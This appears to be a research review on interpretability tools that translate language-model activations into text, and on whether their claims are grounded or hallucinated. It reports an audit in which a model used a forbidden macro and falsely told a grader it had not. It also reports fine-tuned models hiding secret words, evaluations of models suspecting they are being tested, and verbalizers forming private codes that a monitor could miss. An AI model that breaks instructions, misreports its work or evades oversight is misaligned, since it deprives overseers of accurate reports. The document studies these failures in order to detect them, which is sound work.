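The secret words differ greatly in difficulty. Using agreement, the oracle for Qwen3-8B named "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%. On Gemma-3-27B, "rock" was the easier of the two. Changing the word is a small shift, since the type of target model, the question and the oracle stay the same. An auditor who calibrates an oracle on secret words and then asks about hidden goals is relying on the calibration to hold across a much larger shift.

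Agreement among samples has another weakness, which better calibration can't fix for an individual answer. If the activation is uninformative but the oracle still writes "secret" with probability 0.95, about 19 of 20 samples will agree. These samples aren't independent evidence, because they all draw on the same activation and the same language prior.

Ordinary language models also repeat their mistakes. Meyer and colleagues found that in four of nine errors by one model, and two of eight by another, all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. On these errors, a detector based on agreement had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The scores were low partly because the researchers selected errors with complete agreement. More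 worryingly, such errors didn't become rarer as models got larger, although other errors did.

A different model can help detect errors because it often makes different mistakes. Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated a wrong answer to some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same wrong answer to only 9.6% of them. Tan and colleagues detected more of these errors when they added information from a second model's activations. A second oracle might provide a similar check, but oracles trained from the same model on the same examples would probably make many of the same wrong guesses.

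## What it would take to ground each token or claim

Confidence scores and distance tests give only indirect evidence that a decoded sentence is based on the activation. A more direct approach is to list the requirements for a trustworthy sentence and test each one separately. The tests researchers have tried so far work better for a description's theme than for its details. Claims about what a model believes have no source text to check them against.

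### Four conditions

A reader can rely on a decoded claim only if it is grounded, meaning that the activation contains the information, the decoder uses it, and the claim is true. When the activation is unlike those the decoder trained on, whatever made the decoder reliable on familiar activations must also hold for this one.

A claim can be true even though the activation doesn't contain the information. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small language models on made-up stories and had an NLA describe the activation at a fixed point in each story. One description included the correct claim that the character goes on to juggle, although the story reveals the activity only after that point. With eight possible activities, a guess would be right about one time in eight. Checking the description against the finished story would reveal no error.

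A decoder can also fail to use information that is present. Even if the activation contains Ahmed Hassan's country, a verbalizer may output "Egypt" based on the name alone. Li and colleagues blocked this shortcut by shuffling the facts among their invented people. In Dingeto's stories about a marketplace, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the activation) recovered certain details 55% to 72% of the time, but the NLA stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

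Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, suggest two reasons why an NLA might leave out information that the activation contains. The NLA may not have learned to report it yet, or training may not reward reporting it. They followed NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. For most of that time, descriptions named hidden words and injected concepts more and more often, so further training would probably help with these. They also tested whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had solved without writing out its working. Scores rose for about 100 training steps and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that mentioning the method contributes little to reconstruction, so more useful wording gradually replaces it.

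Even when the decoder uses the right information, the claim can be false, as when a verbalizer consistently swaps "Joseon" and "Goryeo".

The fourth condition can fail on its own because a decoder depends on the format of the activations as well as their content. Dingeto fitted probes to one model's activations and then continued to train the model. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' accuracy had fallen almost to chance, but the information was still there, since a linear map fitted on about 7,000 unlabeled pairs of activations restored their accuracy. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a decoder that reads activations from other models through an adapter. It usually did worse than a decoder built from the target model, and the gap was larger for facts about particular people or things than for topics. Changing the target model doesn't always cause failure, though. In the study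 by Torrielli and colleagues, the original verbalizers still named words that fine-tuned copies were hiding.

### A score for single tokens

One way to test whether a decoder used the activation is to replace the activation and see whether the words become less likely. The following score is an illustration, not an established method. The verbalizer writes a description of activation $v$. For each token $z_t$, one then computes the probability of that same token, after the same earlier text $z_{<t}$, with each of $K$ reference activations $v_1,\dots,v_K$ in place of $v$:

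$$s_t=\log\frac{p(z_t\mid z_{<t},v)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(z_t\mid z_{<t},v_k)}$$

With natural logarithms, the score is in nats, and each nat multiplies the probability ratio by about 2.7. If the references are a fair sample of the activations that fit the text so far, the denominator approximates the language prior. The score is then the evidence term from Bayes' rule, which measures how much the activation itself favours the token.

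Suppose the verbalizer gives a king's name a probability of 0.30. With activations from unrelated texts, such as ones about cooking or football, the average probability is 0.001. The score is $\log(0.30/0.001)=\log 300$, or 5.7 nats, so the activation made the name 300 times more likely than the unrelated ones did. But if the reference activations come from other texts about the same dynasty, the average might be 0.28. The score is then only $\log(0.30/0.28)$, or 0.07 nats, because those texts make the name almost as likely.

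Both scores are correct, but the one that uses unrelated texts as the reference tests whether the topic reached the description, while the one that uses texts on the same dynasty tests whether the activation identified the king. Reporting only the 5.7 would make a guess look like a well-supported detail. The references should also be real activations, because a random vector is unlike the verbalizer's usual inputs, and the resulting description may differ from what the verbalizer would write without information.

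The same arithmetic applies to how often descriptions mention a word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen models that were hiding a different word. If every description of the "book" model mentioned it, the score would still be only $\log(1/0.40)$, or 0.92 nats. Hidden words scored higher in Torrielli and colleagues' study, at least 1.5 nats, because on identical prompts a model's own word appeared in at least 12% of descriptions and another model's word in at most 2.8%.

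Many tokens should score close to zero. Grammar determines most uses of "the" and "of", and "dynasty" follows "the Joseon" whatever the activation contains. These words need no grounding, so a low average over a whole description isn't a fault in itself. A token can also score low because it follows from an earlier guess. Facts that follow from a guessed king's name, for example, score about zero but are only as reliable as the guess.

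Scoring single tokens also misses much of the meaning. "The king ordered the arrests" and "the king opposed the arrests" differ in one word, but that word means little without the rest of the sentence. When a long name spans several tokens, the first usually gets most of the score because it makes the others predictable. The verbalizer might also have written "ruler" or "monarch" instead of "king", which splits the probability of one claim among several wordings. Scoring the whole claim would require the total probability of all its wordings. In practice, researchers would have to sample many descriptions and count how many make the claim.

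A high score also doesn't mean that a claim is true. In the earlier example, where the activation specified the dynasty but not the king, a well-trained verbalizer gave king A a probability of 0.40. Measured against unrelated texts, that name would score 6.0 nats and still be wrong 60% of the time. The score is even less informative about truth when the vector is unfamiliar. A random vector that happened to raise a name's probability to 0.90 would produce a high score even though it described nothing.

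### Similar scores for models that read images

No published study seems to have applied such a contrast to a verbalizer's output token by token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared training losses with correct and shuffled summaries, but only averaged over a corpus. Lek and colleagues compared matched and mismatched descriptions, but they used the answers a judge gave after reading them.

Researchers have used such scores on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models have a similar problem, because they can write "a white cat" out of habit without using the image. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, compare the probability of each token of an answer with the real image $I$ and with a blurred copy:

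$$g_t=\log\frac{p(a_t\mid a_{<t},Q,I)}{p(a_t\mid a_{<t},Q,I_{\text{blurred}})}$$

Here $Q$ is the question and $a_t$ is a token of the answer. In training data for LLaVA-1.5, an occurrence of "white" scored 3.59 nats, so the image made it about 36 times more likely. "Black" scored 6.08 and "lying" 5.99, while "the" scored 0.03 and "of" 0.01. Across the data, nouns and verbs scored higher on average than particles and symbols, as expected if the score measures use of the image.

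Lee and Hwang also tested one fixed answer, which described a white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl, with different images. Averaged over the answer's tokens, the score was 0.92 with a matching image, 0.41 with a cat of another colour, and −0.52 with a dog. The negative score means that the answer was less likely with the dog image than with a blurred one. An average can mislead, since the answer still had a clearly positive score with the cat of another colour, even though its claim about the colour was false.

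These results are encouraging, but Lee and Hwang scored reference answers from data sets to test whether the image helped the model predict an answer already known. A verbalizer's output may be wrong, and a wrong claim could depend on the activation as strongly as "white" depends on the image.

Their use of the score for training may be more directly relevant. They trained only on the examples and tokens where the image helped most, and the model learned to use images better from much less data. A similar filter on a verbalizer's training summaries might remove details that the activation can't supply, such as the exact date of a purge in Korea.

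Other studies compare the whole probability distribution over the next token, with and without the image. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) uses the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_{z}p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution with the image and $q$ the one without it. This is the average of the token score over all the tokens that the model might write. The study finds that only a small share of tokens depend strongly on the image. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, to estimate how much each token relies on the image. Neither measure can be negative, so a large value doesn't reveal whether the image supported the chosen word or counted against it.

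Answers also depend less on the image as they get longer. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) reports that this dependence drops sharply during written reasoning, including in models trained with reinforcement learning. If verbalizers behave similarly, the end of a description would depend less on the activation than the beginning does. This would be a problem for NLAs, whose summaries put the feature describing the last token at the end.

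Contrastive decoding goes further and uses the contrast to correct the answer. It adds a multiple of the contrast to the model's scores, which boosts words that the image makes more likely. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) examines this on yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. For some questions where the model wrongly answered "Yes", the correction pushed it further towards "Yes", because the image had contributed to the mistake and the correction gave the image more weight.

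### Checking whole claims

Some decoders produce text that a reader can check directly. Zhao and colleagues' text inverter reconstructs the source, and a reader can run a MAEM's example text through the target model. An NLA writes a description rather than a copy or imitation of the source, so researchers have tried other ways to check its claims.

One check is the deletion test of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which removing true claims harmed the reconstruction most. But the results for single texts were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims. Some of the noise is probably unavoidable. If two snippets both mention the Joseon dynasty, deleting either one barely harms the reconstruction, even though both are true. Deletion also changes the description's length and wording, and wording affects the reconstruction.

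Replacing a claim with a false alternative keeps the text about the same length, but the edit must change nothing else. Dingeto found that one language model made clean edits 68% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text too, which inflated the apparent importance of the claims about sevenfold. Another model made clean edits 99% of the time.

With clean edits, the reconstructor does seem to work slightly better with the original claim. In Denamganaï's test, the original did better than the altered claim 60.2% of the time, which on its own is not clearly above chance. He also replaced single words in six mechanical ways that weren't meant to make the claim false, and the original did better than these versions 48% to 51% of the time. Changing the meaning therefore seems to matter slightly more than changing the wording, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

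Recurrence is easier to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on each text's last ten tokens and counted how often a claim in the final token's description also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. Recurring claims were more likely to be true, and Anthropic's researchers give them more weight in audits. But neighbouring activations come from almost the same text, and the same verbalizer describes them all. If the activations suggest a dynasty and the verbalizer tends to name one particular king from it, that name could recur at every position.

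The same researchers compared descriptions with the features of a sparse autoencoder and generally found strong agreement. These features come from a separate training process, so they are less likely to share the verbalizer's tendencies. However, features tend to represent broad concepts, while an NLA's claims are often more specific. A feature for Korean history would support the claim about the Joseon dynasty but could not confirm or refute a particular book title.

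Bazzani and Mossing tried to improve the claims instead of filtering them. During reinforcement learning, a Claude model compared each description with the source text and with four possible continuations sampled from the target model. It gave a score $s$ from 1 to 9, and the verbalizer received an extra reward of

$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

on top of the reward for reconstruction, where $\beta$ sets the weight. When they applied this throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA invented clubs at Berkeley and Loyola. The other NLA wrote of an academic event, "likely university setting".

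Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, while a judge's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The descriptions mentioned injected concepts less often, but most other scores held up. The judge ignored any claim it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state, so the reward does not directly encourage accuracy in those claims.

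### Passing the reconstruction test with gist or a private code

These checks add to the basic test of an NLA, which is whether the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from its description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this tests whether a description is enough to identify the activation, not whether it is correct. A wrong description can still identify an activation, just as an inaccurate but unique nickname can identify a person.

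A description can score well on reconstruction by quoting the source text, without explaining much. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source on average, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. The extra copying didn't noticeably harm the NLA's final scores on their tests. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the full system, so nearby words alone can provide much of a good FVE.

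Dingeto identifies another way for a description to score well, which is to convey the gist of the text and get the details wrong. He tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary web text. The descriptions had an average reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. He then replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative, one at a time. The score fell by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the claims. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

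Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the reconstructor relies on it, but his test doesn't show whether the verbalizer took the claim from the activation. The 2% is also a lower bound, because the test can miss real dependencies. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, the reconstruction score identified it only 28% of the time. Denamganaï's measurements on a released NLA for the same model help explain this low sensitivity, since the extra error from one false claim lowers the cosine by only about 0.0004. Dingeto subtracts the mean activation first, which makes such differences larger, but many real dependencies could still fall below his thresholds.

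Other evidence supports the conclusion that the score depends mostly on gist. Descriptions kept 89% of their score after paraphrasing, 85% after Dingeto masked the function words, and only 4% after he masked the content words instead. Probes recovered a text's gist from a single activation with about 18% chance-corrected accuracy, and specific facts with about 6%. Many details may therefore be missing from the activation at that layer, in which case a better verbalizer could not report them either.

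Training did little to fix the problem. Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for writing claims that the reconstruction depended on, and the reward increased, but the claims did no better on an independent test. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences. Choosing the most truthful of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

A private code is a different failure, in which the reconstruction depends on false words. Dingeto could study this precisely in the made-up stories because he knew every fact in them. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, and the NLA describes the activation after the first three have appeared. In one, Mia is in the forest with a compass, and will later juggle and find a bead. The table compares descriptions from a standard model and one trained with RECAP, his proposed remedy. The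 effect is how far the reconstruction score falls when he changes the word.

| Fact in the story | Standard: word written | Effect | RECAP: word written | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | Mia | 0.33 |
| forest | market | 0.10 | forest | 0.32 |
| compass | mirror | 0.11 | compass | 0.33 |
| juggle (not yet in the text) | paint | 0.14 | juggle | 0.00 |
| bead (not yet in the text) | shell | 0.00 | acorn | 0.00 |

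For the standard model, the reconstructor relies on "market", "mirror" and "paint", which are all false, and hardly at all on "Mia", which is true. "Paint" can't describe an activity in the story, because the story hasn't mentioned one yet. The verbalizer and reconstructor have evidently come to use the word as a signal for something else in the activation.

Codes appeared in all five standard runs. To check whether they were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's output. The share of coded words that mattered for the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still mattered. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, the true claims should have lost their effect too.

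Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by rewriting the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, and this reduction did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting a description to two or three sentences reduced FVE much more, but both edits also remove information. Denamganaï found that shuffling the words moved the reconstruction seven times as far as paraphrasing did, so word order matters, as it does in ordinary English.

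These results make a code based on unusual wording unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a code based on false meanings. A French translation of "mirror" still means mirror, so a reconstructor that had learned to interpret "mirror" as "compass" could interpret the translation the same way. An independently trained reconstructor would test this better. Codes may also develop more easily in these stories than in real text, because the stories use a small vocabulary and fixed sentence patterns.

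### Training the target model

RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors, changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. While the target model trains, small linear predictors read its activations and try to predict chosen facts, such as the object in the story. The training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text, $L_{\text{facts}}$ is the loss of the linear predictors, and $w$ is a weight. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. Dingeto always measured success with new probes, in case the model and the original predictors had developed a code of their own.

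In the stories, the new probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly, and the loss for predicting text rose by only 0.001 nats. NLAs trained afterwards on these models stated the facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. Dingeto then used the probes to check the NLA's claims, counting a claim as checked if a probe was more than 90% confident about the fact.

| Target model | Part of the story | Claims | False claims | Claims the probes could check |
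|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Already read | 1,200 | 733 | 37% |
| RECAP | Already read | 1,200 | 0 | 100% |
| Standard | Not yet read | 800 | 698 | 0% |
| RECAP | Not yet read | 800 | 706 | 0% |

With the standard model, the probes flagged only 27 of the 733 false claims about what the model had already read, though every flag was correct. RECAP raised coverage of claims about already-read text from 37% to 100% and eliminated the false claims among them. These figures come from one type of story, one training run and one confidence threshold. In the lower half of the table, however, the NLA for the RECAP model invented the rest of the story just as readily. The probes correctly gave no verdict on those claims, but someone reading only the description could not tell them from the accurate ones.

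The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 common content words and trained the model to record which ones had occurred recently. An NLA then named such words correctly 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. A probe on the same activations was right about 80% of the time when it identified a similar share of the words, so the verbalizer doesn't fully convey even information that a probe can easily read. Larger reconstructors, better injection and a direct reward for truth did not close this gap.

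For these words, the probe is therefore more reliable than the verbalizer and can be used to check it. The probe ranked a true claim above a false one with an AUROC of 0.96 for the model with RECAP, compared with 0.82 for the model without it. When Dingeto replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the AUROC was still 0.95 with RECAP but fell to 0.51, about chance, without it.

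RECAP protects only facts that someone chose in advance, and it gave no advantage on words outside the chosen set. Adding it to a finished model requires further training. When Dingeto continued training without RECAP's extra loss, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, but applying that loss at every tenth step preserved most of the benefit. Keeping 64 words readable did not clearly raise the model's loss, but keeping 512 readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. Dingeto has not tested RECAP on a large model. An auditor would also have to know which facts to choose, and a fact such as "the model intends to deceive" has no reliable labels to train on.

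### Claims about what a model believes

During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers found that in one response the model had used a macro after being told not to, and had added a line stating that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, though the response never mentioned one. A reader can confirm from the transcript that the line is false, but not what the model was thinking.

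Even the activation may not show whether such a claim is true. Denamganaï points out that different computations could produce the same vector. If one involved an intention to mislead and another didn't, no decoder could tell them apart from that vector alone.

Researchers can sometimes replace the missing source text with an experiment whose outcome they control. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, followed by one with the square on a wrong answer. They asked the last question again without the square to check whether it had caused the error. A judge had to tell from the NLA's description whether the model had followed the hint. Performance improved for the first 100 training steps but not afterwards, and none of their changes to the NLA helped. One explanation is that an activation contains little information about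 what the model would have done in other circumstances.

To ground claims that a model suspects it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used three manipulations that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion. The first compared evaluations with real use. The NLA flagged more than 5% of responses for suspicion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

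The other two manipulations were rewriting prompts to be more realistic and steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test. One rewrite turned a chemistry question about identifying a compound into a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. The results of both matched the researchers' expectations, though several of the differences for the realistic prompts were small enough to be noise.

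The agreement among the three is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to testing, but it doesn't establish that this is a belief. The first two manipulations change the text, so the verbalizer could be detecting the style of a test. Steering keeps the prompt the same, but the researchers built the steering vector from a prompt stating that the model is being tested. Adding the vector may insert the concept of a test, as the bread vector inserts bread, and the verbalizer could report that concept even if the model had drawn no conclusion about its situation.

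The manipulations also don't establish how often the model suspects a test, and the measure can miss cases. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model openly wrote about being tested in more responses than the NLA flagged. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from very long responses, but sampling more might not have been enough, because descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

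A probe or verbalizer can also read a fact that has no effect on what the model does. With RECAP, Dingeto found that the chosen facts were present in an activation and easy to verify, but the model hardly relied on them at that point. Altering the activation changed the model's behaviour by only about 0.003 on his measure.

To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and observe a change in behaviour, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they turned "reward" into "penalty". The evidence about suspicions of being tested is similar but less specific. On three evaluations, steering the model more strongly away from the idea of a test steadily reduced both the NLA's flags and the model's own written suspicions. The steering direction therefore affects what the model writes, but this doesn't confirm the suspicion in any single description, particularly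 when the model wrote nothing about a test.

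## How this compares with hallucination in language models

Ordinary language models also write fluent, specific claims that nothing supports, which researchers call hallucination. Much of what researchers have learned about its causes applies to verbalizers. The remedies are harder to transfer because most of them require someone who knows whether a question can be answered.

### Contradicting the source and contradicting the world

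An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt, and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or the outside world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, although the word has only one. When asked to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

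A verbalizer's source is an activation, but it also draws on general knowledge from its training, so a single sentence can both contradict the activation and state a false fact. Suppose an activation encodes that a passage is about the Joseon dynasty, and the verbalizer writes that the passage concerns "the Goryeo dynasty, which ruled Korea until 1897". The name contradicts the activation, and the date is false because Goryeo fell in 1392.

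A verbalizer's sentence can also be false about the world but accurate about the activation, or the reverse. If the target model has just read that Paris is in Italy, a verbalizer that reports this statement describes the activation correctly. If the verbalizer changes "Italy" to "France", its sentence is true but misreports what the model read. For an ordinary model answering a geography question, "France" would be the right answer.

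A claim can also be compared with a third thing, the passage. Lek and colleagues used a judge that saw the passage but not the activation, so their error rates measure how often claims contradict the passage. If the activation no longer contains a name that was in the passage, a claim that gives a false name contradicts the passage but not the activation.

### Why language models guess

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, final version) argues that pretraining makes some errors likely, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages them from admitting uncertainty.

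The argument about pretraining holds even if the training text contains no errors. It turns the language model into a classifier that has to separate valid texts from plausible errors. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of errors. The classifier sees an even mix of real training texts and random errors, and accepts a text if the language model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If the classifier is wrong at a rate $e_{\text{class}}$, the share of errors in the text that the model generates is at least

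$$e_{\text{gen}} \ \ge\ 2\,e_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability of the accepted texts under the model with their total probability in the training data.

Suppose someone's birthday never appears in the training data, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets $1/365$, just below the threshold of $1/364$, so the classifier rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies every valid example, and these are half of the examples it is given. No text passes the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero and the bound is $2\times0.5-1/364$, or about 0.997. The model writes a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also about 0.997.

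Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times in training.

A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated because its output would not match the training text. The bound therefore applies to models straight after pretraining, and later training can in principle remove the errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

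Grading works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so it beats abstaining. If a wrong answer costs a point, the same guess earns $0.1-0.9=-0.8$ and abstaining is better. In general, with a probability $p$ of being right and a penalty $L$ for errors, answering beats abstaining when

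$$p-(1-p)L>0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 puts it at 75%.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. They also tried a simple remedy on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost one point. A developer who compared models by accuracy alone would reject the remedy.

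### The same pressures on oracles and NLAs

Verbalizers usually start as chat models, so they inherit any tendency those models have to guess. Oracle training then adds a pressure to guess like the one in pretraining. When an activation lacks a detail, an oracle can't distinguish valid descriptions of that detail from invalid ones, just as a language model can't distinguish the right date from wrong ones for an unknown birthday. The theorem also covers answers to prompts, so if the activation counts as part of the prompt, a calibrated oracle has to make errors about missing details, as in the example of the unnamed king. A language model could learn the birthday from more data, but more oracle training can't recover a detail that the activation doesn't contain.

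The theorem assumes that the prompts come from the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when prompts come from elsewhere, and list distribution shift as a separate cause of hallucination. But the bound can't be used to predict how many more errors an unfamiliar vector will cause, because training keeps $\delta$ small only on familiar inputs and the bound is uninformative when $\delta$ is large.

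The argument about grading applies less directly here, because the standard recipe for training an oracle has no stage that rewards right answers. Accuracy matters later, when researchers compare oracles and choose how to use them. For each test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question and kept the one that worked better on separate validation prompts. Their oracle named hidden words with 21% accuracy. If it answered every question, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer, it would average $0.21-0.79=-0.58$ points per question, while an oracle that never answered would score zero.

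The choice of score can also reverse the verdict on a safeguard, such as the filter that Bauer and colleagues based on agreement among samples. Counting discarded answers as abstentions gives the following scores:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy over all questions | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer kept | 46.6% | 53.4% | 0% | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Only agreed answers kept | 18.3% | 1.1% | 80.6% | 0.18 | 0.17 |

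By accuracy, the filter makes the oracle much worse. With a penalty, it turns a small loss into a gain.

Accuracy grading scores a guess higher than an abstention, but the NLA reward scores the two about equally, because the reconstructor can learn to ignore made-up details. The penalty for departing from the initial summaries then favours guessing, because those summaries are full of specific details.

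### How a model comes to answer or abstain

These pressures explain why guessing is common, but not how a model comes to answer a question it should decline. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how internal features contribute to an answer and found a circuit, active by default, that leads the model to say it has too little information. When the prompt names a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this circuit and the model answers. When the prompt uses an invented name, "Michael Batkin", the circuit stays active and the model declines.

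The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, and the model fairly consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same failure can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Recognising the name suppresses the default refusal, and the model writes a plausible answer. Anthropic cautions that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

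Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a similar mechanism in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. KUQ has questions with no definite answer, SQuAD 2.0 has passages that don't contain the answer, and MuSiQue removes a document needed for a chain of reasoning. Before the model writes its first token, they compute

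$$\Delta=\max_{t\in C}z_t-\max_{t\in A}z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the score of token $t$. The set $A$ contains tokens that begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and $C$ contains all other tokens. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model leans towards answering. In one unanswerable case, $\Delta$ was 3.25, which made the top answering token about 26 times as likely as the top abstaining one.

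The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the models then did 97.6% of the time. On average, 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive $\Delta$, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. $\Delta$ was still usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with a mean AUROC of 0.81. The models' activations therefore contained information about whether a question was answerable, even in many cases where the models answered anyway.

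To find the source of this behaviour, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and MLP. They trained the gates to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then pushed all the gates towards open and, separately, towards closed. A median of 5.2% of the components resisted this pressure. Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining mostly acted in the last fifth of the network, often too weakly to reverse the result.

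Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold lowered the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of wrongly declined questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing the components that promote answering should have made the models abstain more, but changes from abstaining to answering were far more common (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%). Dividing the components into two opposing groups is evidently too simple. Their contributions are still useful, since a small classifier trained on them made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the sign of $\Delta$, and wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable questions.

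The two studies describe different failures. In Claude, a familiar name can suppress a correct refusal, while in the open models, a correct signal to abstain arrives late and is too weak. The studies used different models and methods, so both accounts could be right. Nguyen and colleagues didn't examine wrong answers to answerable questions, so their circuit doesn't explain those errors.

### Whether an injected activation could look familiar

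An injected activation might trigger the known-entity features in a verbalizer by mistake. Neither study tested injected activations, so this is conjecture, but the mechanism is plausible. A verbalizer often starts as a copy of the target model, so it may have inherited the same features and the same default refusal. If the target model has just processed text about a famous athlete, its activation may carry a strong signal that the person is well known. Injecting that signal could suppress the verbalizer's refusal even if the activation lacks the detail needed to answer the question.

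A vector that no text produced could trigger the verbalizer's familiarity signal by accident. For example, a difference between two models might point partly along the direction that the verbalizer uses for known entities. An activation from a late layer, on the other hand, may trigger no familiarity signal because it is in a form that the verbalizer's early layers don't recognise.

A simpler explanation may be enough. The oracle was trained on about a million examples with definite answers, which could have weakened or removed the default refusal. It answered 99.9% of questions in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, so there may be little refusal left to suppress.

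To separate these explanations, researchers could inject activations for famous and invented names, ask for a detail that neither activation contains, and measure $\Delta$ in both the oracle and the chat model it started from. If familiarity is responsible, $\Delta$ should be higher for the famous names. If training removed the refusal, $\Delta$ should be high for both kinds of name in the oracle and lower in the chat model, provided that the chat model can read the injected activations without the oracle's training.

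### Training models to abstain

The obvious remedy is to train on questions that have no answer. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They first trained it on 4,600 worked examples, some of which end in an abstention and an explanation of what is missing. Reinforcement learning followed, with about 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

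| Model's response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the missing information correctly identified | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |
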